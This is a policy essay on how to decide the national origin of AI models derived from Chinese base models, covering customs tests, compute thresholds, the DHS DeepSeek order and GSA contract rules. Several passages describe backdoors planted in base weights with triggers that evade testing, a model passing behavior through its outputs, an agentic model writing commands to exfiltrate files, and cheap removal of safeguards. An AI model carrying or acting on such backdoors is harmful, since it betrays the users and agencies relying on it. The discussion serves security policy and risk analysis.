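Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token. In many large models, they are a small part of the total because the model sends each token through only a few of its many sections, known as experts. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion weights for each token. The factor of 6 is the sum of two operations per active weight to produce a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

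For a base model with 32 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 operations

If the American lab trains the model on another 20 trillion tokens, that adds about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, or 57% of the new total. Fine-tuning the same model on the hotel chain's 100 million tokens would take about 1.9 × 10^19 operations, roughly one part in 150,000 of the original run. Eight modern AI chips might finish that fine-tuning in a few hours. Training an adapter would take somewhat fewer operations, because the computer doesn't need to work out adjustments for the frozen weights.

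The lab has a good argument. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, and the lab has done more pre-training than anyone else. Every weight may have changed, and the new text may have updated or replaced much of what the model had learned. A court that considers materials part of a product's character could fairly say that the materials have changed.

However, as with the corks and the brushes, the product of the work matters, not the amount. The lab started with a general model that writes, translates and answers questions, and ended up with a better one that people would use for much the same things.

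The verdict therefore depends on what the lab trained the model on. If it used more text of a similar kind, the result is probably an improved version of the Chinese model. If the training added a major new function, such as understanding speech when the base model could only read text, the model has probably become American. Awkwardly, a lab could do most of the training and still have no claim to a new origin. A court that disliked that outcome could give more weight to character than to use, so this verdict is less certain than the one on the adapter.

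### Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American company, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. The company says it trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The model has 975 billion weights, of which 41 billion are active for each token. The same formula gives about 1.1 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, nearly four times the figure for the base model in the previous example.

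After pre-training, the company fine-tuned Inkling on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) placed this in the final training phase. That phase was post-training, and the fine-tuning came at its beginning. Most of the post-training compute then went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks, as Raschka's *Inkling architecture benchmark notes* also recounts. Inkling has a second Chinese influence, because its arrangement of experts largely follows the published design of DeepSeek-V3.

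The best argument for treating Inkling as partly Chinese is that early training examples can matter more than their share of compute suggests. They give a model a starting style of reasoning and tool use, which reinforcement learning then builds on. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, argues that a strong teacher model saves a developer part of an expensive process of discovery. Thinking Machines presumably used Kimi K2.5's outputs because they were useful.

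But the substantial-transformation test requires a foreign article that somebody processes, and there was none here. By the company's account, Inkling does not contain Moonshot's weights. Thinking Machines trained its own model on text that Kimi K2.5 produced. An American carpenter who learned from a Japanese teacher still makes American chairs, even when the design is Japanese. If training on a model's outputs carried over its origin, many other models could have several countries of origin, because web text now includes the outputs of models from all over the world.

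Inkling should count as American, about as clearly as Liberty-1 should count as Chinese. Sequoia Capital thinks the share that came from Kimi is irrelevant. The firm cares that an American lab could legally learn from a Chinese model, while the terms for GPT and Claude prohibit equivalent use of their outputs.

The verdict depends on the company's description of how it trained the model. Outsiders can download Inkling and check its design, but the weights include no record of how they were produced. The verdict also doesn't settle whether the model is trustworthy, because a model can pick up unwanted behavior from another model's outputs without sharing any of that model's weights.

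### Rules that already count compute

Some regulators have decided how much further training makes a company responsible for someone else's model, mostly by measuring compute. Their rules don't concern national origin, but they are worth comparing with the customs test because they give specific numbers.

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as writing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider. This usually happens when the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For the example base model, a third is about 9.6 × 10^23 operations, or 5 trillion tokens of further training. The hotel chain would need 50,000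 times as much data to reach that threshold. If the developer has not disclosed the original compute and the modifier cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a third of a fixed figure instead.

If Lee Robinson's figures for Composer 2 are right, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot, which is nine times the European threshold. Even so, Anysphere's duties as a provider would cover only its own changes and new training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. It also says that the guidelines are not legally binding and apply only to the AI Act.

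California nearly set its own threshold in 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. That compute threshold is about ten times what it took to train the example base model.

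SB 1047 also defined a "covered model derivative", which included an unmodified copy and a copy combined with other software. Liberty-1 would have been one if its base had been large enough. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such derivatives from causing critical harm. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

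The milder law that followed, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. After the American lab's 20 trillion extra tokens, the example base model would have a total of about 6.7 × 10^24 operations, still far below the threshold.

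A "frontier developer", however, must itself have used that much compute, or intend to. A company that lightly fine-tuned a very large foreign model might therefore have a frontier model without being a frontier developer. Developers that qualify must publish a transparency report when they release a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The law lets large developers set out how they decide whether a change is substantial.

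These definitions may change. The California Department of Technology must recommend any updates by January 1, 2027, and each year after that, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a model or company is covered. Verification would also be a problem for any customs rule based on compute, because a company's training records are usually private.

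In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a short-lived rule that restricted exports of the most advanced model weights but exempted open-weight models. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that a model derived from open weights was also exempt unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher.

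The same rule treated some models made abroad differently. Under a note reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, controlled foreign-produced models remained controlled even after someone further trained or modified them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

CBP could not determine where a model comes from using any of these rules. Under the European guidelines, a company in Texas and a company in Shanghai that did the same training would both become providers. Anysphere could therefore have a provider's duties in Europe for a model that CBP still considered Chinese.

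### Why compute measures effort

CBP could still borrow a numerical threshold, for instance by ruling that a model gets a new origin once further training exceeds a third of the original compute. Companies would then have more certainty about a model's origin in advance than they have under *Energizer*. But the amount of compute used in further training doesn't show how much of the base model is left.

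Suppose a developer trains a model on 5 trillion tokens but sets the size of each weight adjustment to zero. The computer performs all the usual operations, but the weights don't change. In practice, very small adjustments or repetitive data can have much the same effect. By contrast, training on a few thousand examples takes almost no compute and can teach a chatbot to answer only in French, a change any user would notice at once.

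A percentage also treats all compute as interchangeable, even though later training usually depends on earlier training. If the Cursor team had given its reinforcement learning tasks to a model with random weights, the model would have produced gibberish on every attempt and never earned a reward for correct code. Without the base model, Cursor's training would have had no successes to build on and would have been of little use, however large its share of the compute.

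An experiment by the Cursor team gives some evidence that a finished model's quality depends partly on whoever did the earlier training. The team took a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family, gave it three different amounts of continued pre-training on code, and then put each version through the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that were better at predicting code before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it.

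Compute can also understate how much of a model came from elsewhere. Thinking Machines says fine-tuning on other models' outputs took only a small fraction of its compute. That fraction excludes the compute Moonshot used to make Kimi K2.5 good enough to learn from.

Regulators chose compute for the export rule because they considered it a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Performance is a sensible measure for deciding which models are powerful enough to restrict, but it is a poor guide to hidden behavior because a backdoor may affect only a handful of inputs. A developer could supply 75% of a model's training compute without ever training it on the backdoor's trigger.

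## The view that origin follows the weights

On this view, Composer 2 would remain Chinese for security purposes even if a customs court ruled that it was American, because whoever made the base weights had the best opportunity to put something harmful in them, and later training by another company doesn't undo that. The most prominent supporters are the two chairmen who investigated Anysphere and Airbnb. When they opened the inquiry, they objected to the American products as well as to the models they were built on. They said that building on Chinese models threatened "critical infrastructure Americans use every day" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026).

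On this view, a model is Chinese if any model in its lineage is Chinese. Liberty-1, the hotel chain's adapted model, Composer 2 and the American lab's heavily retrained model would all be Chinese, and so would a merged model with one Chinese parent. Inkling would not, because its weights do not descend from a Chinese model. The rule is simple because nobody would have to measure compute or decide whether a model had a new use.

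### The comparison with Huawei

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China open their November 2026 report with the history of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment. In 2012, the House Intelligence Committee warned that the companies' equipment threatened American networks. Phone carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove and replace it. The committees give a similar account of the Chinese drone maker DJI. Police departments, farmers and power companies already relied on its drones by the time the government restricted new foreign-made drones in December 2025.

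The chairmen think models will be harder to remove than radios on cell towers, which people can at least find. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into its own software. The chairmen believe the base model's training still shapes how every such product behaves, and that customers may never learn where the model came from. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, doubts that buyers will solve this themselves. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports him saying that companies and utilities would always ignore security to save money up front. If he is right, only a mandatory rule would work.

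The comparison is most convincing on timing, since a ban costs less before a technology has spread. It is less convincing on how the harm would happen. Network equipment usually depends on its manufacturer for software updates, which give the manufacturer repeated chances to interfere, whereas Moonshot cannot change or switch off a model that someone has already downloaded. Some models are also easy to replace. DoorDash told the committees that it could switch most of its uses to another model almost immediately.

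The chairmen also worry about dependence. Some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company could keep running the weights it already had, but it might not get the next version.

### What the original developer leaves behind

The security argument applies even if the original developer has no control over the model after release, because it would need to plant a backdoor only once. The developer chose the training data, which buyers usually never see, and ran all of the original training. A company that later fine-tunes the model uses examples of its own tasks, which are unlikely to include a trigger the company doesn't know about. Fine-tuning might disrupt the backdoor, but only by accident.

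Chinese law matters mainly before a model is released. The Department of Homeland Security has written that China's legal system gives its intelligence services "extensive authority" to access private companies' infrastructure. An intelligence service with that access could in principle plant a backdoor in a model by altering its training data or weights before release. An American company could then fine-tune the model in good faith and pass the backdoor on to its customers. A backdoor in a popular base model would also give an attacker a way into thousands of products at once.

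The committees found that the models' behavior and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That is plausible for backdoors, but it is just as true of models from any other country. A clean test result is also weak evidence against the finding, since a model with a well-hidden backdoor would pass too. The case for treating Chinese models differently therefore depends on who made them and what pressure the Chinese government could put on those people.

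Another passage in the report weakens the claim that derivatives carry the original model's behavior. The chairmen warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from the newest open-weight model made by Zhipu, a Chinese developer, for a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. Developers train safeguards into a model, so at least some trained behavior is cheap to remove. But someone removing a safeguard can ask a dangerous question, see the model refuse, and train it until it answers, which a company can't do with a backdoor it doesn't know about.

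The chairmen also describe break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are a reason to worry about criminals using capable open-weight models, but they are not evidence of hidden behavior. Keeping Chinese models out of American agencies would not have stopped the attacker.

### Whether a ban needs proof

No one appears to have shown publicly that a major Chinese developer deliberately planted a backdoor in a model it released. The committees' report has a classified annex, so officials may know more than they have published. Still, a ban based on the public evidence would be a precaution.

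A precaution can be reasonable without proof of a backdoor. Suppose replacing a model would cost an agency $1 million, and a working backdoor would cause $1 billion in damage. Replacing the model is worthwhile if doing so lowers the chance of that damage by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the worst possible damage were $2 million, the chance would have to fall by more than 50 percentage points. The replacement might also have hidden problems, so the agency has to compare the risks of both models. By this reasoning, a ban makes much more sense for software that controls a power grid than for a chatbot that answers questions about check-in times.

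The committees' proposal follows this reasoning only in part. Smalley reported that their 12 recommendations include a ban on China-developed models in federal contract work and in sensitive critical infrastructure functions. The infrastructure ban depends on what the model does, but the ban on contract work seems much broader. If "China-developed" includes derivatives, a contractor would break the rule by using Composer 2 either to tidy up a spreadsheet or to write software for a weapon.

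The idea predates the investigation. An earlier Select Committee report on DeepSeek suggested barring federal agencies and contractors from procuring Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*.

### The DeepSeek removal order

DHS has already restricted some products that other companies build with a Chinese developer's models. In an order dated July 24, 2026, and published on October 20, it told federal civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and to remove its products from their systems immediately. The removal requirement covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). The order exempts the agencies' national security systems and their systems for the most sensitive intelligence.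 Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek in their own business, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) noted.

The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates. Composer 2 and Airbnb's assistant are built on models from Moonshot and Alibaba, so their base models do not make them subject to the order.

DHS issued the order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude products and suppliers it considers security risks. These exclusions are separate from customs origin, so DHS could still require agencies to remove a retrained DeepSeek model even if Customs and Border Protection ruled that it was American. American developers can be excluded too. The Defense Department removed the American AI company Anthropic from its supply chain, and a federal appeals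 court upheld the decision on a broad reading of the same act, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

Most of the risks that DHS listed come from DeepSeek's own service. The company's servers are in China, it collects personal information from people who open accounts, and users may send sensitive data to China when they type prompts into its apps. DHS also cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. None of these risks would apply to a retrained DeepSeek model running on an agency's own servers in Virginia. The only listed risk that clearly would apply is that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

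EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) pointed out that DHS did not say anyone had breached federal data or that Chinese authorities had seen agency information. On the day DHS published the order, Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said that China opposes "overstretching the concept of national security". This objection isn't very persuasive as a defense of DeepSeek's app, because governments have ordinary reasons to keep official data off foreign servers. South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025 over similar concerns. The objection is stronger against the rule on third-party products, because most of the reasons DHS gave do not apply to a model that an American company runs itself.

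### What "developed using DeepSeek implementations" covers

The scope of that rule depends on the phrase "DeepSeek implementations", which has no settled meaning. Bot Mutiny quotes the order at length but does not define the phrase. In software, an implementation is usually a working version of a design, so the phrase most naturally means a DeepSeek model that someone can run, whether DeepSeek hosts it or another company has downloaded it.

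News reports have reworded the phrase in ways that would lead to different results. Bot Mutiny describes products "built on" DeepSeek implementations, which fits a fine-tuned model well and a distilled one less well. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a ban on any technology built with the aid of DeepSeek's models, which could cover almost anything a DeepSeek model had helped someone make.

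A fine-tuned model is the easiest case, because its developer starts with DeepSeek's weights and changes them, and so has plainly used a DeepSeek implementation. The amount of further training makes no difference, because the phrase has no exception for a model that has become a different product. An agency would have to remove a retrained DeepSeek model even if the American developer had supplied most of the compute.

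A distilled model probably falls within the phrase too. Its developer has to run a DeepSeek model to collect the answers, which is "using" it in the ordinary sense, even though the product contains none of DeepSeek's weights. Including distilled models also makes sense for security, since unwanted behavior can pass through a model's outputs. But including them goes further than the view that origin follows the weights. As a general rule about origin, it would be awkward, because DeepSeek's own models might then be partly American. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models.

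The wording is hardest to defend when applied to code. Suppose a programmer asks a DeepSeek model to write one function for a payroll program. Under a literal reading, the programmer has developed the program using a DeepSeek implementation, and any civilian agency that runs it must remove it. There is some reason for concern, because a model with a backdoor could write code with a security hole. But people can read and test code in a way they can't read weights, and a software company may have no record of which lines came from which model. DHS probably did not intend this result. A court might well limit the wording to products that contain or run a DeepSeek model, since the phrase appears in the order next to DeepSeek's own products. That reading would also exclude most distilled models.

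An even broader reading would cover products that copy DeepSeek's published methods. Agencies might then have to remove Inkling, which borrows from DeepSeek-V3's design but contains none of DeepSeek's weights. This seems wrong, because a company that writes its own version of a published design is not using DeepSeek's implementation.

The order may also have a gap. According to Bot Mutiny, the third-party wording is in the duty to remove products, while the ban on purchases covers only DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products. If so, an agency could buy a retrained DeepSeek model from an American company and then have to remove it at once. EconoTimes treats both duties as covering the same products, which is probably what DHS meant.

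### Narrower wording in other bans

Other American bans on DeepSeek mostly identify products by who made them. In December 2025, Congress banned the use of DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' national security systems, apparently as part of the defense act for fiscal 2026, which included that year's intelligence bill. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, a provision of this kind covers the DeepSeek application "or any successor application or service", including on systems that contractors operate. A successor usually means a later version or a replacement, so few people would call a model that an American company fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights the successor to DeepSeek's app.

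A Senate bill, S. 765, would apply similar wording to executive agencies. It covers the DeepSeek application and any successor "developed or provided by High Flyer", the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, or by a company that High Flyer owns, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The bill probably would not cover an American derivative, because the agency would be using an American company's product, though a lawyer could argue that DeepSeek "provided" the weights inside it. The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* bars state employees from using any application "developed by DeepSeek" on state equipment. That wording is much narrower than "developed using" and would not normally include another company's model.

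The No Adversarial AI Act would instead cover models created by companies with ties to the Chinese Communist Party and other foreign adversaries, according to MeriTalk. Representative Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the Select Committee's senior Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2025, and it had not passed by October 2026. The government would publish a list of such AI systems, and agencies could not adopt them except for purposes such as research and counterterrorism, according to The Washington Times (2025).

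Whether the bill would cover a derivative model depends on who counts as the model's creator. A Qwen model fine-tuned in Texas would be outside the ban if its creator is the last company to train it, but covered if its creator is the company that made the base weights. In the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), Moolenaar said the bill would ban "all foreign adversary AI models" from federal systems, but that leaves the same question open.

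The bill's process for getting off the list doesn't fit derivatives well either. A company would have to show that it had removed itself from the influence of America's adversaries, but an American fine-tuner may never have been under that influence. The problem is that its model descends from Chinese weights, and no change in ownership or management would alter that.

Congress has used broader wording for computer chips. From December 2027, agencies may not buy electronic products or services that "include" chips from three Chinese manufacturers, under a proposed rule described in Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The nationality of the company that assembled the product makes no difference.

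The same verb would work less well for models. A product made with a LoRA adapter would be covered because it includes the base weights unchanged. After full fine-tuning, almost every weight may be slightly different, and a company could argue that the product no longer includes the original model. Distilled models and ordinary code would not be covered. A law meant to follow the weights would work better if it named derivatives directly, as California's vetoed SB 1047 did, and defined them as models whose weights descend from the original's.

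### Finding the derivatives

Even a well-drafted ban would be hard to enforce. Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026) identified third-party products as a major tracking problem. Federal contractors would have to do much of the tracking themselves. A standard contract clause requires them to check a government website for new exclusion orders at least every three months. If an order might affect their supplies, they must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they use anything it prohibits, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. Subcontractors have the same duties, as Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) explained.

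This system works best when a product carries the name of a banned supplier. The first order under the act concerned the software company Acronis, and a contractor could search its purchases for that name, but a derivative may have an American name and seller. The contract clause covers products "produced or provided by a source" under an order, and the source of a fine-tuned model might be the American company that sells it. The clause also covers prohibited articles, so the model could still be banned, but the contractor would have to know what the model was built from.

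If Anysphere had built Composer 2 from a DeepSeek model, a contractor might have found out by asking the company, but would have had no particular reason to ask until Fynn identified the base model.

The DeepSeek order also gave American suppliers little chance to argue for an exception. Agencies had 60 days to request one, and had to give a "compelling justification", such as harm to an essential function, and describe any other ways to reduce the risk. A fine-tuned model running on isolated servers might have been a reasonable candidate. Counting from July 24, the period ended on September 22, about four weeks before the order was made public. An agency could have applied in time, but a supplier that learned of the order from the public notice would have been too late to ask an agency to apply.

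The committees want a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials. Both would make such inquiries easier if developers reported honestly. Without reliable records, a ban on derivatives would mostly affect companies that disclose their base models, and would give other companies another reason not to disclose theirs.

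## The view that control and tested behavior matter more

Most of the risks that DHS listed in its DeepSeek order come from DeepSeek's own service, and they disappear when an American company runs the same model on its own machines. People who hold the third view therefore ask who runs the model, which governments can give the operator orders, and how the finished product behaves in tests. They think a buyer learns more from the answers than from knowing where the base weights were trained.

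### What hosting changes

Whoever runs a model decides where its prompts and outputs go. DeepSeek could pass prompts from its app to officials, cut off a customer, or replace the model overnight with one that behaves differently. It can do none of this to a company that has downloaded the weights and runs them itself.

Many companies rent the model from an American host, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, which leaves the host with these powers.

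| | Chinese developer's own service | American host | Buyer's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the prompts | The developer | The host | The buyer |
| Who can switch the model off | The developer | The host | The buyer |
| Who can change the model without notice | The developer | The host | Nobody outside the company |
| Who trained the base weights | The developer | The developer | The developer |

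Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, has argued that what matters most is who owns and operates the server. This seems right for data. An American model running on a Chinese company's servers would expose a user's prompts to the Chinese government more than a Chinese model running on Airbnb's servers in the United States. Keeping the server in the United States isn't enough to protect the data, because if a Chinese-owned company ran a data center in Virginia, Beijing could still pressure its parent company.

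Running a model locally removes these risks only if the company does it carefully. Weight files in some older formats can run hidden code when opened, so a cautious company uses a format that holds only numbers. A model that works as an agent can also write commands that the software around it may carry out. If that software has internet access, a model with a backdoor could write a command to send a file abroad. The company can prevent this by blocking the connection.

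The last row of the table is the same in every column because whatever the base model learned in training, including any backdoor or political slant, stays in the weights whichever server runs them. Supporters of this view would test the product for such behavior.

### Why test the finished product

A model's country of origin is a rough guide to its behavior. If origin follows the weights, Liberty-1, an unmodified copy, has the same origin as Composer 2, which has had a great deal of further training. Testing the product as customers use it captures the effects of that training, the hidden instructions and any filters. It can also find faults in American models, which a rule about Chinese weights would not cover.

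However, tests need a clear standard. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for agencies across the federal government, has reserved the right to test contractors' models for, among other things, "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry, the legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, as saying she doesn't know exactly what that means. Two officials could run the same test on the same model and disagree about whether it passed.

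### From "American AI" to American control

In 2026, GSA twice rewrote the contract clause that includes its testing right. The changes are the clearest case of American officials moving away from a rule based on where a model's parts were made.

The phrase "American AI" goes back to memorandum M-25-22, in which the White House budget office told agencies in April 2025 to maximize their use of AI developed and produced in the United States, as far as the law allowed. GSA's first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, in March 2026, turned this preference into a ban. The draft cited the memorandum, defined American AI systems as "AI systems developed and produced in the United States", and required contractors to use only those systems. It also prohibited "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities".

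The law firm Baker Botts doubted that anyone could apply this definition. An American company's model might depend on chips made in Taiwan, open-source parts from several countries, and training data labeled by Kenyan workers. Jenner & Block, another firm, warned contractors that the ban covered foreign open-source components of a model. The draft also treated allies and adversaries alike, barring French components as well as Chinese ones.

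GSA published a very different version on June 17. Contractors would now have to "maximize the use of" models that met certain criteria, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explained. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, set out the criteria:

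- A company incorporated in the United States and subject to American law develops, manages and operates the model.
- No foreign government can force anyone to hand over government data, or operational details that would put the model's integrity or security at risk. In addition, no organization under the "direction, influence, or control" of an adversary government, in Parker Poe's (2026) paraphrase, may develop, manage or operate the core components. The Commerce Department keeps the list of adversaries, and China is on it.
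- "Incidental foreign-developed components" are acceptable, with open-source components and published research as examples, if they bring no security risk or foreign control that would violate the other criteria.

GSA told contractors to judge foreign components by "objective criteria such as ownership, control, hosting, and security posture". It also asked the public whether the draft dealt with foreign owners who might change a model in ways that could "covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions". That question is mainly about changes someone could make to a model after the government had started using it, but "develops" in the criteria still refers to the model's past.

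### A Qwen model under both drafts

Suppose a Texas company downloads one of Alibaba's Qwen models, fine-tunes it to summarize permit applications, and runs it for a federal agency on its own servers in Virginia.

Under the March draft, the company would have lost because Alibaba developed the base weights, which are a component by any ordinary meaning of the word. The company could argue that it had developed the product in the United States, but a contracting officer would probably not accept that even full fine-tuning had made the weights the company's own.

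The outcome under the June draft is less certain. In the model's favor, the company manages and operates it, and Beijing can't demand government data from a server that no Chinese company controls. But Alibaba did most of the development, and the base weights are surely a core component. Because Alibaba is a Chinese company subject to Chinese law, an official would probably find that it was under the Chinese government's influence.

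The exception for incidental components doesn't help much. Qwen is hard to call incidental when it provides most of the product's abilities, even though it is an open-weight model and so close to GSA's example of open-source components. The exception also doesn't apply to components that violate the rule on adversary control.

The Qwen model would therefore fail the criteria, but that might not exclude it. A duty to maximize the use of qualifying models seems to allow others, perhaps when no qualifying model does the job as well. A stricter contracting officer could treat the rule on adversaries as a separate ban. Either way, the company would take a risk by offering the model when American alternatives were available.

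The revision helps other models more. If the Texas company had started with a French base model, the March draft would have excluded it. Because France is not an adversary, the only question under the June draft would be who had "developed" the model. Part of Inkling's design comes from DeepSeek-V3, and the June draft lists published research among the acceptable foreign components. The draft less clearly covers Inkling's fine-tuning on Kimi K2.5's outputs, but no Chinese company developed or controls its weights.

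The June draft is therefore a compromise between the second and third views. It judges most foreign components by the control they give someone, but for the core of a model, it still matters whether the developer answers to an adversary government.

### What contractors objected to

In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a group of companies that sell to the government, asked GSA to explain whether open-weight models with foreign contributors counted as incidental. The coalition had in mind an easier case than Qwen, in which an American organization maintains a model and a few foreign programmers contribute code. It wanted GSA to confirm that such contributions were not, by themselves, foreign control.

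More broadly, the coalition complained that GSA would hold contractors responsible for things they can't see or change. Most contractors rent a model from a large AI company on fixed terms. They don't know what data it was trained on, and they may learn of an update only when the supplier publishes release notes. The coalition also argued that a model's neutrality depends mostly on its training data and weights, so a contractor could follow every configuration rule and still be liable for the base model's behavior.

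This complaint partly supports using open-weight models. The Texas company can keep the same file for years, run any test it likes and tell the agency exactly when the model will change. A contractor that rents an American model may not be able to do any of these things. But the Texas company knows no more than that contractor about the original training data.

One disclosure rule in the June draft shows the problem. It required contractors to report whether anyone had modified or configured their model to comply with foreign laws or policies. The coalition replied that suppliers usually don't share this information. For a Qwen model, the answer might well be yes, because companies that offer chatbots to the public in China must follow official content rules. But the Texas company would have no reliable way to find out what Alibaba had changed to comply.

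*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that larger companies also objected, with Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among those worried about the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Nvidia has a commercial interest in this rule because it sells chips to people who run models of every origin, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest, since a developer who never receives government data can't leak it.

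### The clause in force

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September 2026 as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its normal purchasing rules before formally amending them. Contracting officers could use the clause at once, and it took effect on October 19. GSA can withdraw it or make it permanent through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments. On November 27, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) still described the rulemaking as a future step.

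The final version follows Andrews' principle in some respects. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that contractors now have to pass requirements on only to subcontractors that handle government data. The clause covers AI that the government buys and generally excludes tools that contractors use internally. The March draft would have barred a contractor from using Composer 2 to write software for an agency. This is now generally allowed, as long as the agency neither receives nor uses the tool itself and the contracting officer hasn't decided otherwise.

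According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), however, GSA's clause still has requirements on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. Contractors do not have to pass these on for a "fully open model", whose developer has published its training data and code as well as its weights. This exemption does not cover models released with weights alone, so if the Texas company supplied its Qwen model through a larger contractor, that contractor would have to pass the requirements on to the company.

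Alibaba would probably not count as a subcontractor, because it would never handle the agency's data. Nobody would have to ask it for assurances about how it trained the model, and the American companies would be responsible for weights they didn't make.

The clause also provides for the tests that supporters of the third view want. The government can run automated assessments and suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that makes a model noticeably more biased, less safe or less truthful. According to Pullin and colleagues, the June draft let GSA keep its test questions secret unless it relied on the results to penalize a contractor for bias. Secret questions make it harder for a company to train a model just to pass.

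### The reply from the other side

Supporters of a rule based on the weights can accept almost everything above about data and updates, but they reply that a company cannot learn what is in the weights by owning a server, and that a test shows only how a model behaves on the inputs someone tried.

Suppose an agency gives the Texas company's model 10,000 permit applications, chosen at random, and finds no bad summaries. If the model failed on 3 in 10,000 applications, the chance of seeing no failures would be

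(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 5%

The agency can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate on ordinary applications is lower than that. Such testing is useful for finding common mistakes. But whoever planted a backdoor would choose a trigger that almost never appears in ordinary applications, and could then submit an application containing it. The agency's control of the server wouldn't prevent this, because the system's purpose is to read text from strangers. Keeping the test questions secret wouldn't help either, because the attacker needs to know only the trigger.

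Control can still limit the damage. If the permit model has no internet access and an employee reads each application before deciding, a backdoor can do little more than produce a misleading summary. A coding model is harder to contain because its output leaves the server and becomes part of other software. The final clause is weakest here because it generally doesn't cover a contractor's internal coding tools. As a result, an agency that carefully tests a chatbot that answers parking questions might still accept software written with a model it has never heard of.

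GSA's exemption for fully open models suggests that it takes part of this reply seriously. Hosting an open-weight model is no different from hosting a fully open one, so control can't be why GSA treats them differently. It probably does so because outsiders can examine a fully open model's training data. Even then, they would have to search trillions of tokens for something they might not recognize, and trust that the developer published the data it actually used.

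## Whether backdoors survive fine-tuning

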